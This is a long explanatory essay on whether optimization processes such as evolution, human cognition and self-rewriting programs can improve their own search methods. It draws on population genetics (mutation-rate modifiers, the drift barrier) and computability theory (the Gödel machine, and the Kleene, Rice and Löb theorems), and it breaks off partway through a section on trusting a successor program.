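# Can an optimization process optimize itself, and can humans deliberately reshape their own cognition?

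## The question and the levels it depends on

An optimization process reliably reaches outcomes that rank high by some criterion and are rare among all possible outcomes. Natural selection is one, because it produces animals that survive and breed, while almost any random arrangement of the same atoms would do neither. A person designing a bridge is another, and so is the training algorithm that adjusts a neural network until it can recognize a face. It is much less obvious whether such a process can improve itself. The same doubt applies to people, who have rebuilt most of their surroundings but still think with brains they didn't design.

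This form of the question owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2008 essay for the blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that optimization processes have nearly always improved their products and left the process itself almost untouched. He also claimed that humans improve their sciences and tools but not the brain that produces them. These claims are harder to test than they look because one first has to decide what counts as the process and what counts as its product.

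### Measuring optimization

Yudkowsky introduced the idea with a car. A random arrangement of its atoms would almost certainly not roll, let alone carry a passenger. A car is therefore extremely improbable relative to a random draw, and a process that regularly produces cars does work that random shuffling does not. A few months later, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he proposed a way to quantify that work.

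The measure needs a ranking of outcomes from worse to better and a way to count them. Take the outcome that the process actually reached. Count every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the one reached, and divide by the total number of outcomes. This gives the chance that a random draw would have done as well. The power of the process, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal:

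bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes ranked at least as high as the one reached)

Suppose a lock has ten switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, and only 1 in 1,024 matches or beats the result of opening the lock, so opening it scores 10 bits. Each further bit halves that fraction.

The number depends heavily on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of this measure and its rivals, replaces the simple count with a default probability distribution, roughly what would happen if nobody acted. A reader commented on how much the result then depends on that default. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same taco is worth few bits in Berkeley and many in the desert, and someone has to decide what the right default is.

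The measure also leaves out effort. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that it makes no reference to the number of trials, and this matters for self-optimization. Someone who opens the lock by trying settings one after another will need about 512 tries on average, while someone who learns to hear each switch click into place will need about ten. Both score 10 bits, though the second search is vastly better. The measure therefore reveals an improvement in the process only if we hold effort fixed and see how many bits the process now achieves. Yudkowsky dealt with effort separately, in posts from his debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who was his co-blogger. There he distinguished optimization resources, such as computing power and trials, from optimization efficiency, which is how well a mind uses them.

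Yudkowsky acknowledged that applying any of this to evolution or to people is an approximation. Neither has a consistent utility function, a single numerical scale of preference that fits all its choices. Gene pools can even evolve to extinction. An observer also has to infer the ranking from behavior, and *Defining optimization* notes that one could claim any outcome was exactly what the system was "optimizing" for. Most definitions would also count a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Yudkowsky replied that talk of optimization must help with prediction, which it does when one can foresee where a system will end up but not the steps in between. The marble doesn't qualify because one can foresee its steps. A microbiologist who gives bacteria a low dose of antibiotic can say that resistance is likely, but not which mutation will come next. By that standard evolution and people qualify,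 if loosely.

### The 2008 argument

Yudkowsky began by separating the object level, which holds the things a process improves, from the meta level, which is the process that improves them. In biology before humans, the object level contains dinosaurs, butterflies and cats, and the meta level contains mutation, selection and sexual recombination (the shuffling of two parents' genes). The anatomy of a cat is far more complicated than "mutate, recombine, reproduce". He thought this was to be expected, because billions of years of selection produced the cat, while natural selection started in a tidal pool without any optimizer to design it.

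Then he listed the exceptions, which changed the process itself. Cells bundled genes together, DNA separated the storage of information from the moving machinery, and sex added mating and recombination to a cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. He thought a competent programmer would have come up with all of these in the first ten minutes, yet biologists use them to divide the history of life. He concluded that changes to the process are powerful and very rare. The rest of the time, one adaptation opens the way to the next while the procedure that finds them stays the same. He compared this to a jumper who leaps from island to island, with good islands tending to lie near better ones, but never changes his legs. He called the unchanging procedure a "protected interpreter". In computing, an interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program, which normally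 cannot alter the interpreter. More generally, a protected level is a part of the improving process that the process itself cannot alter.

Before humans, brains hardly mattered as optimizers, since what a cat learns is lost when it dies and a beaver cannot work out how to build a hive. Language and writing let humans pass on and accumulate skills. But he argued that they did this with the same prefrontal cortex, temporal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers, so science runs on a brain architecture it has not changed. He granted that science is a meta-level invention, because it tells people how to think, but he called its effect on the brain comparatively shallow. Inventing Bayes's theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should shift a belief, did not make its inventor reason by it. That would have required a knowledge of the brain, and a power over it, that nobody had. Science also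 depends on the human brain, since telling a chimpanzee to test ideas by experiment achieves nothing.

A program able to rewrite its own design would break this pattern. In December 2008, Yudkowsky gave the example of a sufficiently capable program asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary object-level problem, but if the program stores its own memories with the old algorithm, it can install the new one and approach the next problem as a changed program. The machine code and the laws of physics would still be fixed, but on his account they do none of the optimizing. Whether some level must always stay fixed is a question for theory. He argued that a self-rewriting program would either be too weak to improve itself much or take off in a way that Earth's history gives no guide to. He described all this as reasoning by analogy, good at best for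 qualitative predictions.

The historical part of the argument contains two claims, that changes to the process have been rare and that the human ones have been shallow, and either could be true without the other. Hanson objected to Yudkowsky's use of history because the great accelerations do not line up well with the changes Yudkowsky had picked out. Some things are also hard to assign to a single level. The enzymes that repair DNA are parts of an organism, encoded by genes and shaped by selection, just like teeth, but they also help determine how many copying errors reach the next generation. They therefore belong to both levels, which means that "object" and "meta" are roles that one thing can play at once.

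Yudkowsky seems to have recognized some of this, because by December he was using five levels and calling the boundaries "semi-arbitrary". For a human, the levels are natural selection, which built the brain; the brain's own circuitry; knowledge about how to discover things, such as science and mathematics; ordinary knowledge, such as how gravity works; and a specific job, such as building a bridge. Someone who learns statistics has changed the third of these levels. Whether that counts as changing "the process" depends on where one draws the boundary, and much of the dispute about humans is about where to draw it.

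### Four meanings of self-optimization

People who say that evolution or humanity already optimizes itself may have any of four things in mind.

They may mean that earlier products make later products easier to find. Once some fish had sturdy, fleshy fins, legs could evolve through a series of modifications to those fins, which worms did not have. A student who has learned calculus can solve many physics problems that would otherwise each have needed a separate trick. Yudkowsky accepted that this kind of feedback occurs and placed it on the object level, because the search has a better starting point but still works the same way. An accelerating record of discoveries or adaptations therefore does not show that the process has improved. To show that, we would have to run the old and new processes from the same starting point, with the same effort, and compare them.

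They may mean tuning, which is changing the settings of a search method that otherwise stays the same. A gene variant that raises the mutation rate makes a population try more variants per generation, but still by mutation and selection. A person who drinks coffee to concentrate for longer is tuning her own thinking. Yudkowsky's example was a series of drugs, each adding five IQ points. He thought these would slightly affect the protected level and could speed up economic growth, but would not much change the fundamental structure of optimization. A new setting can also be worse than the old one. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a higher mutation rate also produces more harmful mutations.

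In a stronger sense, self-optimization means replacing the search method. Sex is the standard example in evolution. Recombination can bring together in one descendant two useful mutations that arose in separate lines, whereas an asexual line has to wait for both to occur in succession. The human counterpart might be a gardener who has always judged fertilizers by general impression and who now fertilizes only half her beds and compares the crops. She can detect effects that she would have missed before, however closely she paid attention. But she has to carry out the new method with the same brain, and she may slip back into general impressions by next spring, which is the point of the remark about Bayes's theorem.

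Last, the criterion may change. When peahens come to prefer showy tails, cocks with showy tails leave more offspring, even if the tails are a burden in every other respect. The birds' own preferences have altered which traits count as fit, although leaving descendants still decides the matter. A lawyer who stops wanting promotion and starts wanting evenings with her children has likewise changed the ranking by which she steers. It is awkward to call this an improvement, since one must ask by which ranking. An evening at home may stand near the top of the new one and near the bottom of the old, so bits counted before the change and bits counted after it are not comparable. (Nor can anyone raise her score by ceasing to care. If all outcomes rank equal, every one of them scores zero.)

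The two 2008 claims are mainly about tuning and replacement. People who cite Moore's law or the growth of scientific knowledge in reply are often describing the first kind of feedback, which Yudkowsky never denied.

### Where the system begins and ends

"Itself" is as ambiguous as "optimize". Biologists and philosophers have long argued over which entities natural selection acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes one distinction that came out of that argument, between replicators, which produce copies of themselves, and interactors, such as an individual deer, which interact with the environment as wholes. In the earlier example of a gene variant that raises the mutation rate, the gene conducts no search, and neither does the organism carrying it, because an organism does not evolve during its lifetime. The search belongs to the lineage,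 whose later members will explore variants at a different rate from their ancestors. So "evolution changed its own search" can be true of the lineage even though it is false of every gene and organism in it.

The Encyclopedia of Life Sciences' *Selection* (2001) rates the turnover of individuals as high and that of species as very low, so selection among species has far fewer rounds in which to favor a better way of evolving. The units can also change. Okasha's *Units and levels of selection* (2009) describes the major evolutionary transitions, in which free-living units combine into a larger whole that is itself a new unit. During a transition, selection can operate at both levels at once, so there may be no single answer to what is doing the changing.

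The human case has the same structure. A neuron adjusts its connections according to rules it does not set. A person chooses what to practice and so, indirectly, which connections change. In that sense, everyone who has learned to read has altered their own brain. Yudkowsky's claim holds only if it refers to the rules by which neurons learn, not to the resulting connections. A society can gain a great deal of optimizing capacity without any of its members thinking better. In his reply to Hanson, reprinted in Yudkowsky and Hanson, Yudkowsky allowed that farming may have left individual brains working slightly worse, through poor nutrition. But there were eventually a hundred times as many brains, with surplus food to support specialists. When parents select an embryo for its genes, a brain does turn out differently, but it belongs to someone else. One could call that self-modification by a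 family or a species, but not by a person.

### Kinds of evidence

Yudkowsky was later more cautious. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treated the returns that a mind gets from reinvesting its abilities in itself as a set of open questions. It proposed that each side state formally which of its possible assumptions the historical record had already refuted. That record is the only place to look for the effects of the largest changes, such as sex or writing, but it is a single run with no control group.

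Other evidence is better controlled but covers less. Mathematical theory can establish the conditions under which selection would favor a change in the mutation rate, or a program could safely rewrite itself, but not how often those conditions hold. Researchers can freeze ancestral bacteria and yeast and later compete them against their descendants. This comes close to the fair comparison described above, though over thousands of generations rather than millions of years. With simulated organisms, an experimenter can replay a history with one mechanism switched off, but in a world whose basic rules the experimenter wrote. Software that edits its own code can log every edit, so it gives the clearest view of which level changed, though mostly on tasks that a computer can score quickly. In humans, randomized trials can isolate the effect of a training program or a drug, usually over weeks or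 months and usually on test scores. Natural experiments, such as a law that keeps children in school for an extra year, can cover much more of a person's life, but an extra year of school changes many things at once.

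## Theory: how natural selection acts on mutation and recombination

Suppose a bacterium has a slightly less thorough version of a DNA repair enzyme. It feeds and divides as well as its neighbors, but its descendants differ more from one another. Population geneticists call the gene variant responsible a modifier allele because it alters how inheritance works, for instance by changing the mutation rate or the amount of recombination. If natural selection spreads such alleles when they help a lineage adapt, evolution can improve its own search. If selection removes them or doesn't affect them, evolution can't improve its search, at least not this way. Modifier theory is the branch of population genetics that studies when each of these outcomes occurs.

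### Direct and indirect selection

If an allele makes every deer that carries it faster, its carriers leave more offspring and the allele spreads. This is direct selection. A modifier allele with no such effect can spread or die out only through the mutations it causes, which biologists call indirect selection. If the less thorough enzyme lets a harmful mutation through, the mutation and the allele are in the same genome, and both disappear when that line dies out. If it lets a useful mutation through, the allele spreads with it. Indirect selection is harder to predict because the same allele causes different mutations in different carriers, and because recombination can later separate the allele from those mutations.

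Both kinds can act on a single allele. Weinreich, Sgouros and colleagues (2026), in *Wanted*, give the example of certain RNA viruses, which do better the faster they copy their genomes. A copying enzyme that works faster without proofreading can spread for its speed alone, raising the mutation rate as a side effect. A rise in the mutation rate therefore does not by itself show that selection favored a wider search.

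### Why a settled population favors less variation

The reduction principle is one of the few general results in this field. In *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, Van Cleve (2023) credits it to Feldman, Liberman and their colleagues. It applies to a very large, randomly mating population in a constant environment, where selection acts through survival and gene frequencies have settled at an equilibrium. A rare modifier allele then appears that changes only the rate of mutation, recombination or migration. Its growth factor, λ, is the average number of copies that each copy leaves in the next generation. The allele invades if λ is above 1 and dies out if λ is below 1. Under these assumptions, a rare modifier can displace any rate except the lowest possible one, which is typically zero.

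Once a population reaches equilibrium, selection has already made the fittest available genotypes common, so a random mutation in one of them will usually make it worse. An allele that lowers the mutation rate therefore leaves more of its copies in fit genomes.

Selection acts on recombination in a similar way. Suppose that gene variants A and B work well together, as do a and b, while the mixed pairs Ab and aB do badly. Selection will have made AB and ab common. A parent with one of each can pass on either pair intact, but because of recombination it sometimes passes on Ab or aB instead. An allele that suppresses recombination avoids this loss, and it gives nothing up, because the environment isn't going to change and the mixed pairs will keep doing badly.

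So when a population has nothing left to gain from further adaptation, selection favors alleles that reduce mutation and recombination. Evolution is then changing its own process, but in the opposite direction from what people usually mean when they say that evolution improves itself. The change also leaves the population with less variation to draw on if the environment changes later.

### A model of when more variation wins

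The reduction principle depends on the population having settled. Weinreich and colleagues use a deliberately simple model to show what happens when it hasn't. Take one trait, such as the depth of a bird's beak, and let z be its distance from the best value, so that the best value is 0. Fitness r falls with the square of that distance:

r = r_best − z²

A parent at z₀ has offspring whose values vary around z₀ in a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. A modifier allele changes s and leaves z₀ alone. The change in fitness from parent to offspring is then z₀² − z². The average of z² among the offspring is z₀² + s², so the average change is

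z₀² − (z₀² + s²) = −s²

Variation is therefore harmful on average, and by the same amount wherever the parent is. This holds even far from the optimum, where half the offspring land closer to it than their parent, because a step away from the optimum increases the squared distance more than an equal step toward it reduces it. For example, a parent at distance 2 has a squared distance of 4. An offspring 0.4 closer has a squared distance of 1.6² = 2.56, a gain of 1.44, while an offspring 0.4 farther away has a squared distance of 2.4² = 5.76, a loss of 1.76.

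With s = 0.4, the average change for this parent's offspring is −0.16, but the better half gain about 1.12 and the worse half lose about 1.44. If an allele cuts s to 0.05, the average loss shrinks to 0.0025, but the better half gain only about 0.16.

The high-variation allele can still win because r is a growth rate, and growth compounds. Suppose the offspring pass on their trait values, and treat each half as a single line growing at its average rate. After one unit of time, relative to the parental type, the better line has multiplied by e^1.12, or about 3.1, and the worse line has shrunk to e^−1.44, or about 0.24, so two individuals have become about 3.3. For s = 0.05, the same calculation gives about 2.02. Although the high-variation allele lowered average r at first, it gained because selection multiplied the better line, which now holds more than nine-tenths of the allele's surviving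 copies.

None of this helps a parent already at the optimum. Any change from 0 then lowers fitness, so no better line can arise and multiply, and selection always favors the allele for less variation, as the reduction principle predicts.

More variation also stops helping at some point. The average loss grows with the square of s, while no offspring of a parent at distance 2 can gain more than 4, however wide the spread. Weinreich and colleagues infer that some intermediate amount of variation is best, but they have not yet calculated that amount. They also acknowledge that experiments or observations must determine whether losses accelerate and gains level off this way in nature. The model's even split between better and worse offspring is also optimistic. Harmful mutations far outnumber useful ones in real genomes, so the better offspring may be a tiny minority rather than half.

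### Change, linkage and population size

Weinreich and colleagues name three things that should shift the best amount of variation, one of which is how fast the environment changes. If the optimum keeps moving in one direction, the population trails behind it, and the faster the optimum moves, the larger the gap. With a larger gap, offspring that happen to vary in the right direction have more to gain.

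Van Cleve describes a more precise result for environments that alternate between two states every T generations, when mutation switches a gene between two forms, each suited to one state. If the modifier never separates from that gene, a modifier that sets the mutation rate at about 1/T cannot be displaced by any other. If the environment switches every 50 generations, that rate is about 1 in 50, or roughly one mutation per environmental switch. This is more than a million times the human mutation rate at a single DNA site, so the result fits a specialized switching gene better than a whole genome. Selection can also favor recombination when conditions vary, because a mixed pair that did badly last year may do well this year.

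How long the modifier stays with the variants it causes matters just as much. In an asexual species it stays with them permanently, so a mutator (a strain with a raised mutation rate across its whole genome) keeps the full benefit of any useful mutation it produces. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates them. If they are far apart in the genome, they have an even chance of separating each generation and stay together for two generations on average. The useful mutation may still spread through the species, but the mutator benefits only briefly. In Van Cleve's alternating environments, the favored mutation rate falls as recombination between the modifier and the gene increases, then drops abruptly to zero. Mutators should therefore do much better in bacteria than in animals.

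Whether selection favors a mutator also depends on population size. In a small population, chance outweighs slight differences in fitness, a process called random genetic drift. As the population grows, selection can act on smaller differences. It acts first on the steady harm from a mutator's harmful mutations, because they are common. Useful mutations are rare, and they help a mutator only in a population large enough to produce them regularly. In a population away from its optimum, selection should therefore work against mutators at moderate sizes and favor them at very large ones. Researchers have observed this reversal, called sign inversion, in several systems.

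### The drift barrier

If most mutations are harmful and many species are reasonably well adapted, why hasn't selection driven mutation rates close to zero? In *Evolution of the Insertion-Deletion Mutation Rate Across the Tree of Life* (2016), Sung, Ackerman and colleagues favor the drift-barrier hypothesis of the geneticist Michael Lynch, a coauthor. It holds that selection keeps improving DNA copying and repair until the next improvement would help so little that chance determines whether it spreads. Another explanation is that accurate copying is slow or takes extra resources, but they point out that cells can copy more accurately without dividing much more slowly, and that bacteria divide fast and have low mutation rates.

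Figures in *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, 2026) show where that point lies for people. Saeidi and colleagues assume that a new human mutation lowers fitness by 0.00004 on average. Suppose a mutator adds three mutations to each egg or sperm of a parent with two copies of it. The added mutations stay with it for about two generations, so the strength of selection against it is roughly 3 × 2 × 0.00004 = 0.00024. The strength of drift is 1 divided by twice the effective population size (the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift). Saeidi and colleagues estimate that size at 20,000 for ancestral humans, so the strength of drift is 0.000025, about a tenth of the strength of selection. Selection will therefore keep this mutator rare. If it added only 0.3 mutations, selection against it would be no stronger than drift.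 A human egg or sperm carries nearly forty new mutations, so selection could hardly prevent the spread of an allele that raised the mutation rate by 1 percent.

The hypothesis predicts that species with large effective populations should have low mutation rates. Sung and colleagues compared 15 species, from bacteria to humans. They estimated an effective population of about 180 million for the bacterium *E. coli* and 20,000 for humans, and the human mutation rate per DNA site per generation is nearly 70 times higher. The comparison risked circular reasoning because they inferred population size partly from the rate of single-letter mutations, so they tested a different kind of mutation, small insertions and deletions, which cells repair largely by other means. They multiplied the rate of insertions and deletions by the amount of protein-coding DNA, and population size accounted for 89 percent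 of the variation in the result (on logarithmic scales).

The pattern is strong, but it comes from species whose population sizes differ enormously. Saeidi and colleagues doubt that the hypothesis explains differences among close relatives such as primates, which have similar effective population sizes and also differ in generation time. Where the drift barrier does hold, selection is too weak to improve repair enzymes further, so a high mutation rate is not evidence of a well-designed search. This would explain why humans mutate more than bacteria.

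### Competing mutations and dead ends

The conditions look more favorable in large populations of microbes, where several useful mutations can arise in different cells at about the same time. Without recombination, the lines that carry them must compete. A line usually needs several further mutations before it takes over, so its prospects depend heavily on which mutations are still available to it. Ferrare and Good (2024), in *Evolution of evolvability in rapidly adapting populations*, calculated how much this matters, using the chance that a new modifier allele takes over the population relative to the chance for an allele with no effect.

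For an allele that changes the rate of useful mutations, this relative chance is approximately

(new rate ÷ old rate)^(x ÷ b)

where x is the lead of the fittest individuals over the population average and b is the benefit of a typical useful mutation. If the lead equals four such mutations, an allele that raises the rate by 20 percent has 1.2⁴, or about twice, the chance of a neutral one. An allele that makes each later mutation 20 percent more beneficial does far better. In a population of 100 million, with typical benefits of 1 percent and a useful mutation in one birth per 100,000, their formula gives it more than twenty times the neutral chance. The extra benefit speeds the line's growth at every step, and each round of growth produces more cells in which the next mutation can occur. An allele like this can win even if it carries an immediate cost larger than the benefit of a typical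 useful mutation.

But the same competition can also favor an evolutionary dead end, an allele that closes off all further useful mutations. In Ferrare and Good's model, selection favors such an allele if its immediate benefit is greater than about 0.4 of the lead x. If the lead equals four typical mutations, the threshold is about 1.6 mutations. The allele's lineage takes over before its rivals can catch up, and then adaptation stops. Future mutations matter only while the competition is being decided, which usually takes a handful of further mutations, and a large enough head start outweighs them.

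These results assume an asexual population in a constant environment. Frequent recombination would separate the modifier from the mutations whose benefits help it spread, and the model leaves out alleles that become beneficial only after conditions change.

### Learning from past environments

Ferrare and Good assume that an allele can make later mutations more beneficial. The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that this can happen through development, the process by which genes build a body. In many animals a change to one gene alters several traits together, because genes regulate one another. Selection can change these regulatory links, and so change which bodies a random mutation is likely to produce.

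A hypothetical bird feeds well if both halves of its beak are long or both are short, and badly if they don't match. If a separate gene controls each half, a short-beaked population stays short-beaked, because lengthening one half alone is harmful. If both halves respond to a shared regulator, a single mutation can lengthen them together. When long beaks are spreading, a link that makes both halves grow helps its carriers immediately. The same link later makes it easier to evolve short beaks again, but selection need not favor it for that future benefit.

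*Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (Kounios, Clune and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a simulation of 100 genes and 100 traits. Each trait's value depended on other traits, which made the fitness landscape rugged, with many peaks separated by less fit intermediates. At first each gene controlled one trait, but the regulatory links between genes could also mutate. These links evolved slowly, and selection acted on them only through their immediate effect on fitness. The researchers let the population climb to a peak, scrambled the gene values but kept the links, and let it climb again. They did this 1,600 times, for 5,000 generations each time.

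Links that suited peak after peak grew stronger, and links that suited one peak but not the next grew weaker, so the links gradually came to match the landscape. Simple neural networks learn associations by the same arithmetic, strengthening connections between units that are active together. Kounios and colleagues then started evolution from 1,000 random points, with and without the evolved links. Evolution never found either of the two best trait patterns, out of about 10³⁰ possible ones, without the links, but found one every time with them. The bodies at the starting points were about equally fit in both cases, so the gain came from a better search rather than a better start. Evolved links also helped on landscapes built from random interactions, where no pattern can satisfy every demand at once.

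However, the population had been evolving on the same landscape for eight million generations. Adapting to new conditions is harder, and whether past selection helps depends on what those conditions share with the old ones. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved simulated logic circuits and RNA molecules under changing goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways. The evolved circuits and molecules adapted quickly to new combinations of those subgoals.

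*How evolution learns to generalise* (Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues, 2017) examined when this fails. Selection favored only three of a family of eight insect-like body plans, which combined the same parts in different ways. Evolution often memorized those three, a problem known in machine learning as overfitting. Two standard remedies for overfitting also worked here. Adding random noise to the selective environment, or penalizing regulatory links so that fewer or weaker ones evolved, led development to produce members of the family that selection had never favored. The environment also had to switch at a moderate pace, neither very fast nor very slow.

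### The foresight objection

The biologists Paul Sniegowski and Helen Murphy, among others, have objected that selection can favor an allele for what it has done, but not for what it might do for distant descendants. On this view, a high mutation rate cannot have evolved *so that* a species could adapt later. Lynch adds that selection on most changes to the genome is weak in many-celled species, whose long-term effective populations may be below 10,000. Drift and mutation could then explain much of how their genomes are organized, without any selection for evolvability (the capacity to produce adaptive heritable variation).

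Weinreich and colleagues reply that indirect selection needs no foresight. A mutator spreads because it has already produced a useful mutation and is still linked to it, and it declines when the harmful mutations it produces outweigh that gain. Kounios and colleagues reply with an argument about the kind of variation rather than its amount. A learning system can do well on new cases without foreseeing them, because they share a structure with earlier ones.

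Both replies refute the claim that selection could *never* improve evolvability, but the objection still holds in many particular cases. In a sexual species, recombination soon separates a mutator gene from the beneficial mutations it has produced, and past regularities are no help if the next environment lacks them. Even where the replies hold, selection need not favor what is best in the long run. It can favor dead ends, and simulated populations, described in a later section, can fail to reach the mutation rate that would serve them best.

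Selection could act on evolvability itself, but Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025) conclude in their review *Evolvability* that no study has yet convincingly shown this. Evolvability may instead have changed as a consequence of selection on something else. They note that adaptive explanations generally rely on some form of selection among groups or lineages, and they call for experiments that test these explanations against nonadaptive ones, citing a recent *Pseudomonas* experiment as a model.

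### Tuning, replacement and the criterion

In modifier theory, selection can raise or lower mutation and recombination rates. It lowers them in a well-adapted population in a stable environment. Selection for higher rates is most plausible in large asexual populations that face new conditions.

The theory is less useful for understanding how the search method itself gets replaced. We can use it to predict whether an allele for more recombination will spread in a species that already has it, but not how often a mutation will produce something as elaborate as sex in the first place, so it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's claim that such changes are very rare.

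The learning account falls between the two. A mutation rate is one number and can store almost nothing about past environments. A network of 100 genes has up to 10,000 links, which together determine which bodies mutation tends to produce. Changes to these links can replace much of the way candidates arise, while survival and reproduction still decide which ones remain. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (2015), by Watson, Mills and colleagues, goes further, arguing that the mechanisms of variation, selection and inheritance all change over evolutionary time. If so, Yudkowsky's picture of a jumper who never changes his legs is wrong even for the long stretches between inventions like sex. The evidence described here for this stronger view comes from simulations, in which the researchers chose the landscape and how often the population returned to it.

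None of these models includes a change in the criterion for fitness. The environment may shift, but the researcher sets the rule that assigns fitness to each body, and nothing that evolves can change that rule. Explaining how the peahens' preferences alter which males count as fit would require a different kind of theory.

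## Theory: whether a procedure can rewrite itself

A modifier allele changes how a population searches, but models of such alleles hold the rest of the search fixed. Computer scientists and logicians have studied the more general case, in which a procedure may rewrite any part of itself. The first difficulty is a regress. Suppose one program sorts a company's mail, and a second program improves it by trying small changes to its code and keeping those that make it sort faster. The second program never changes. A programmer could write a third to improve the second, but however many programs are added this way, the last one never changes.

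### Three ways to end the regress

One answer is to let the stack of improvers go on forever. But a finite machine cannot store infinitely many programs, so any real stack has a top program, which stays fixed.

Another answer is to accept that the system's top level stays fixed. The computer scientist Eric Baum defended this view on a mailing list, and Yudkowsky quoted and answered him in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006). Baum's example was an artificial economy in which small programs bid for the right to act. The auctioneer picks the highest bid without using any knowledge of the problem. Baum thought a designer could get just as powerful an intelligence by improving the programs and never changing the auctioneer. Yudkowsky replied that this had little to do with self-improvement, because if the whole system can work on its own design, it hardly matters which layer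 contributes most or which one improves.

However, a fixed top level can make a procedure very slow. Leonid Levin's Universal Search runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks their answers. On problems whose solutions are quick to check, it is as fast as the best possible program, apart from a constant factor. But *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) points out that this factor is typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Universal Search can never reduce it because it cannot alter its own method.

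The remaining answer is a loop in which a program takes its own code as input and edits it, so there is no separate improver to improve.

### How a program can contain its own description

It may seem that a program could not contain its own full text, because it would have to be longer than itself. The way out is to use one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as material for the instruction to work on. For example:

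Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who applies the instruction to the quoted words will write out the whole line again, including the instruction. In nearly every programming language, programmers have used this method to write short programs that print their own code.

Kleene's recursion theorem, named after the logician Stephen Kleene, makes this general. Let f be any computable procedure that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some other data x. Then there is a program p such that, for every x,

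p(x) = f(p, x)

In other words, p does what f would do if given the text of p. If f counts the letters in a text, p counts its own letters. If f replaces the sorting routine in a text with a faster one and runs the result, p makes that change to its own text and runs the result.

But a program can have its own text without being able to compute what that text will do. For example, it might print itself perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it will ever stop running. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes a structural description, which is enough for a machine to copy itself, from a functional one, which a machine needs to improve itself. Kleene's theorem provides only a structural description.

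### The Gödel machine

The best-known procedure of this sort is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm and need not be good. It also has a proof searcher and a set of axioms, the statements from which proofs begin. The axioms describe how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, what the starting software is, and what the designer knows about the environment. They also define the machine's utility, usually the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. Computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, counts against this utility.

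The searcher tests short programs that write proofs. These programs can add to a proof only through a few instructions, such as one that copies in an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference, so a false step can't get in. In each round the searcher gives more time to shorter programs, and in the next round it doubles the time and begins again. It is looking for a proof of one kind of statement:

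expected utility of switching to the new code now > expected utility of carrying on with the old code

When it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite anything in the software, including the searcher and the axioms.

The right-hand side of this condition, the value of carrying on, includes everything the searcher might find later. Suppose the machine's expected reward is 100 if it never changes, and rewrite A would raise this to 110 but end the search for further rewrites. If continuing to search has an expected reward of 140, because something much better is likely to turn up, A fails the test. A rewrite that kept the search going and made it faster might have an expected reward of 145, and would pass.

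This is nearly the whole proof of Schmidhuber's optimality theorem. For any formally stated utility function, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck on a rewrite that is good now but blocks better ones. He also argues that the loop removes the regress, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for all the later rewrites it will lead to, so no separate level is needed to judge those.

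"Optimal" is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite, or that it will end up with the best possible program. The axioms can also be consistent but wrong about the environment, in which case the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful and install it.

The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better according to the old one. It could also make itself stupid. Schmidhuber notes that it might delete its proof searcher to save time in an environment where pressing the same lever as fast as possible earns the most reward.

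### Improvements that no proof can reach

Gödel showed that if a consistent formal system can express ordinary arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms, some true statements cannot be proved in it. A Gödel machine must therefore pass over some rewrites that would help. It must also pass over those whose proofs are too long to find in time. Schmidhuber is not troubled by this, because if nobody can prove that a change is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". But people often adopt unproved improvements by trying them. Schmidhuber's earlier programs did something similar, undoing any change to themselves that had not led to faster reward. He considers this method weaker in theory, but it needs no proof. Later programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine also test their rewrites instead of proving that they help.

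Rice's theorem sets another limit. No general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it does has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result for pairs of an agent and a proposed change to it: no universal certifier of improvements can exist. An argument of this type starts by supposing that a certifier exists that always finishes and is always correct. By Kleene's theorem, someone could then write a change that obtains its own text and runs the certifier on itself. If the verdict is "improvement", the changed agent does badly from then on, and if the verdict is "no improvement", it does well. Either verdict is wrong, so the certifier cannot exist.

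According to the paper, better tests cannot remove this problem. Restricting the question to a finite list of proposals, with a bounded evaluation of each, does remove it. For example, a program can easily find out which of fifty proposed changes solves the most of a thousand set tasks within a minute per task, though the answer applies only to those tasks and that time limit. Schmidhuber had made much the same reply to Rice's theorem, arguing that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime. These results rule out a certifier that works in every case, but not a machine that proves many particular improvements. However, Yampolskiy (2015) raises the further possibility that a system that keeps improving will outgrow its ability to analyze itself.

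### Trusting a successor

Suppose a program controls a dam and opens a gate only after proving that this is safe. It could replace itself with a faster version that uses the same proof system, T, and follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance every decision the new version will face, so it needs a general argument: the new version will open a gate only if T proves this is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so the new version will be safe.

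The step "whatever T proves is true" is the one that fails. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to any statement φ:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ

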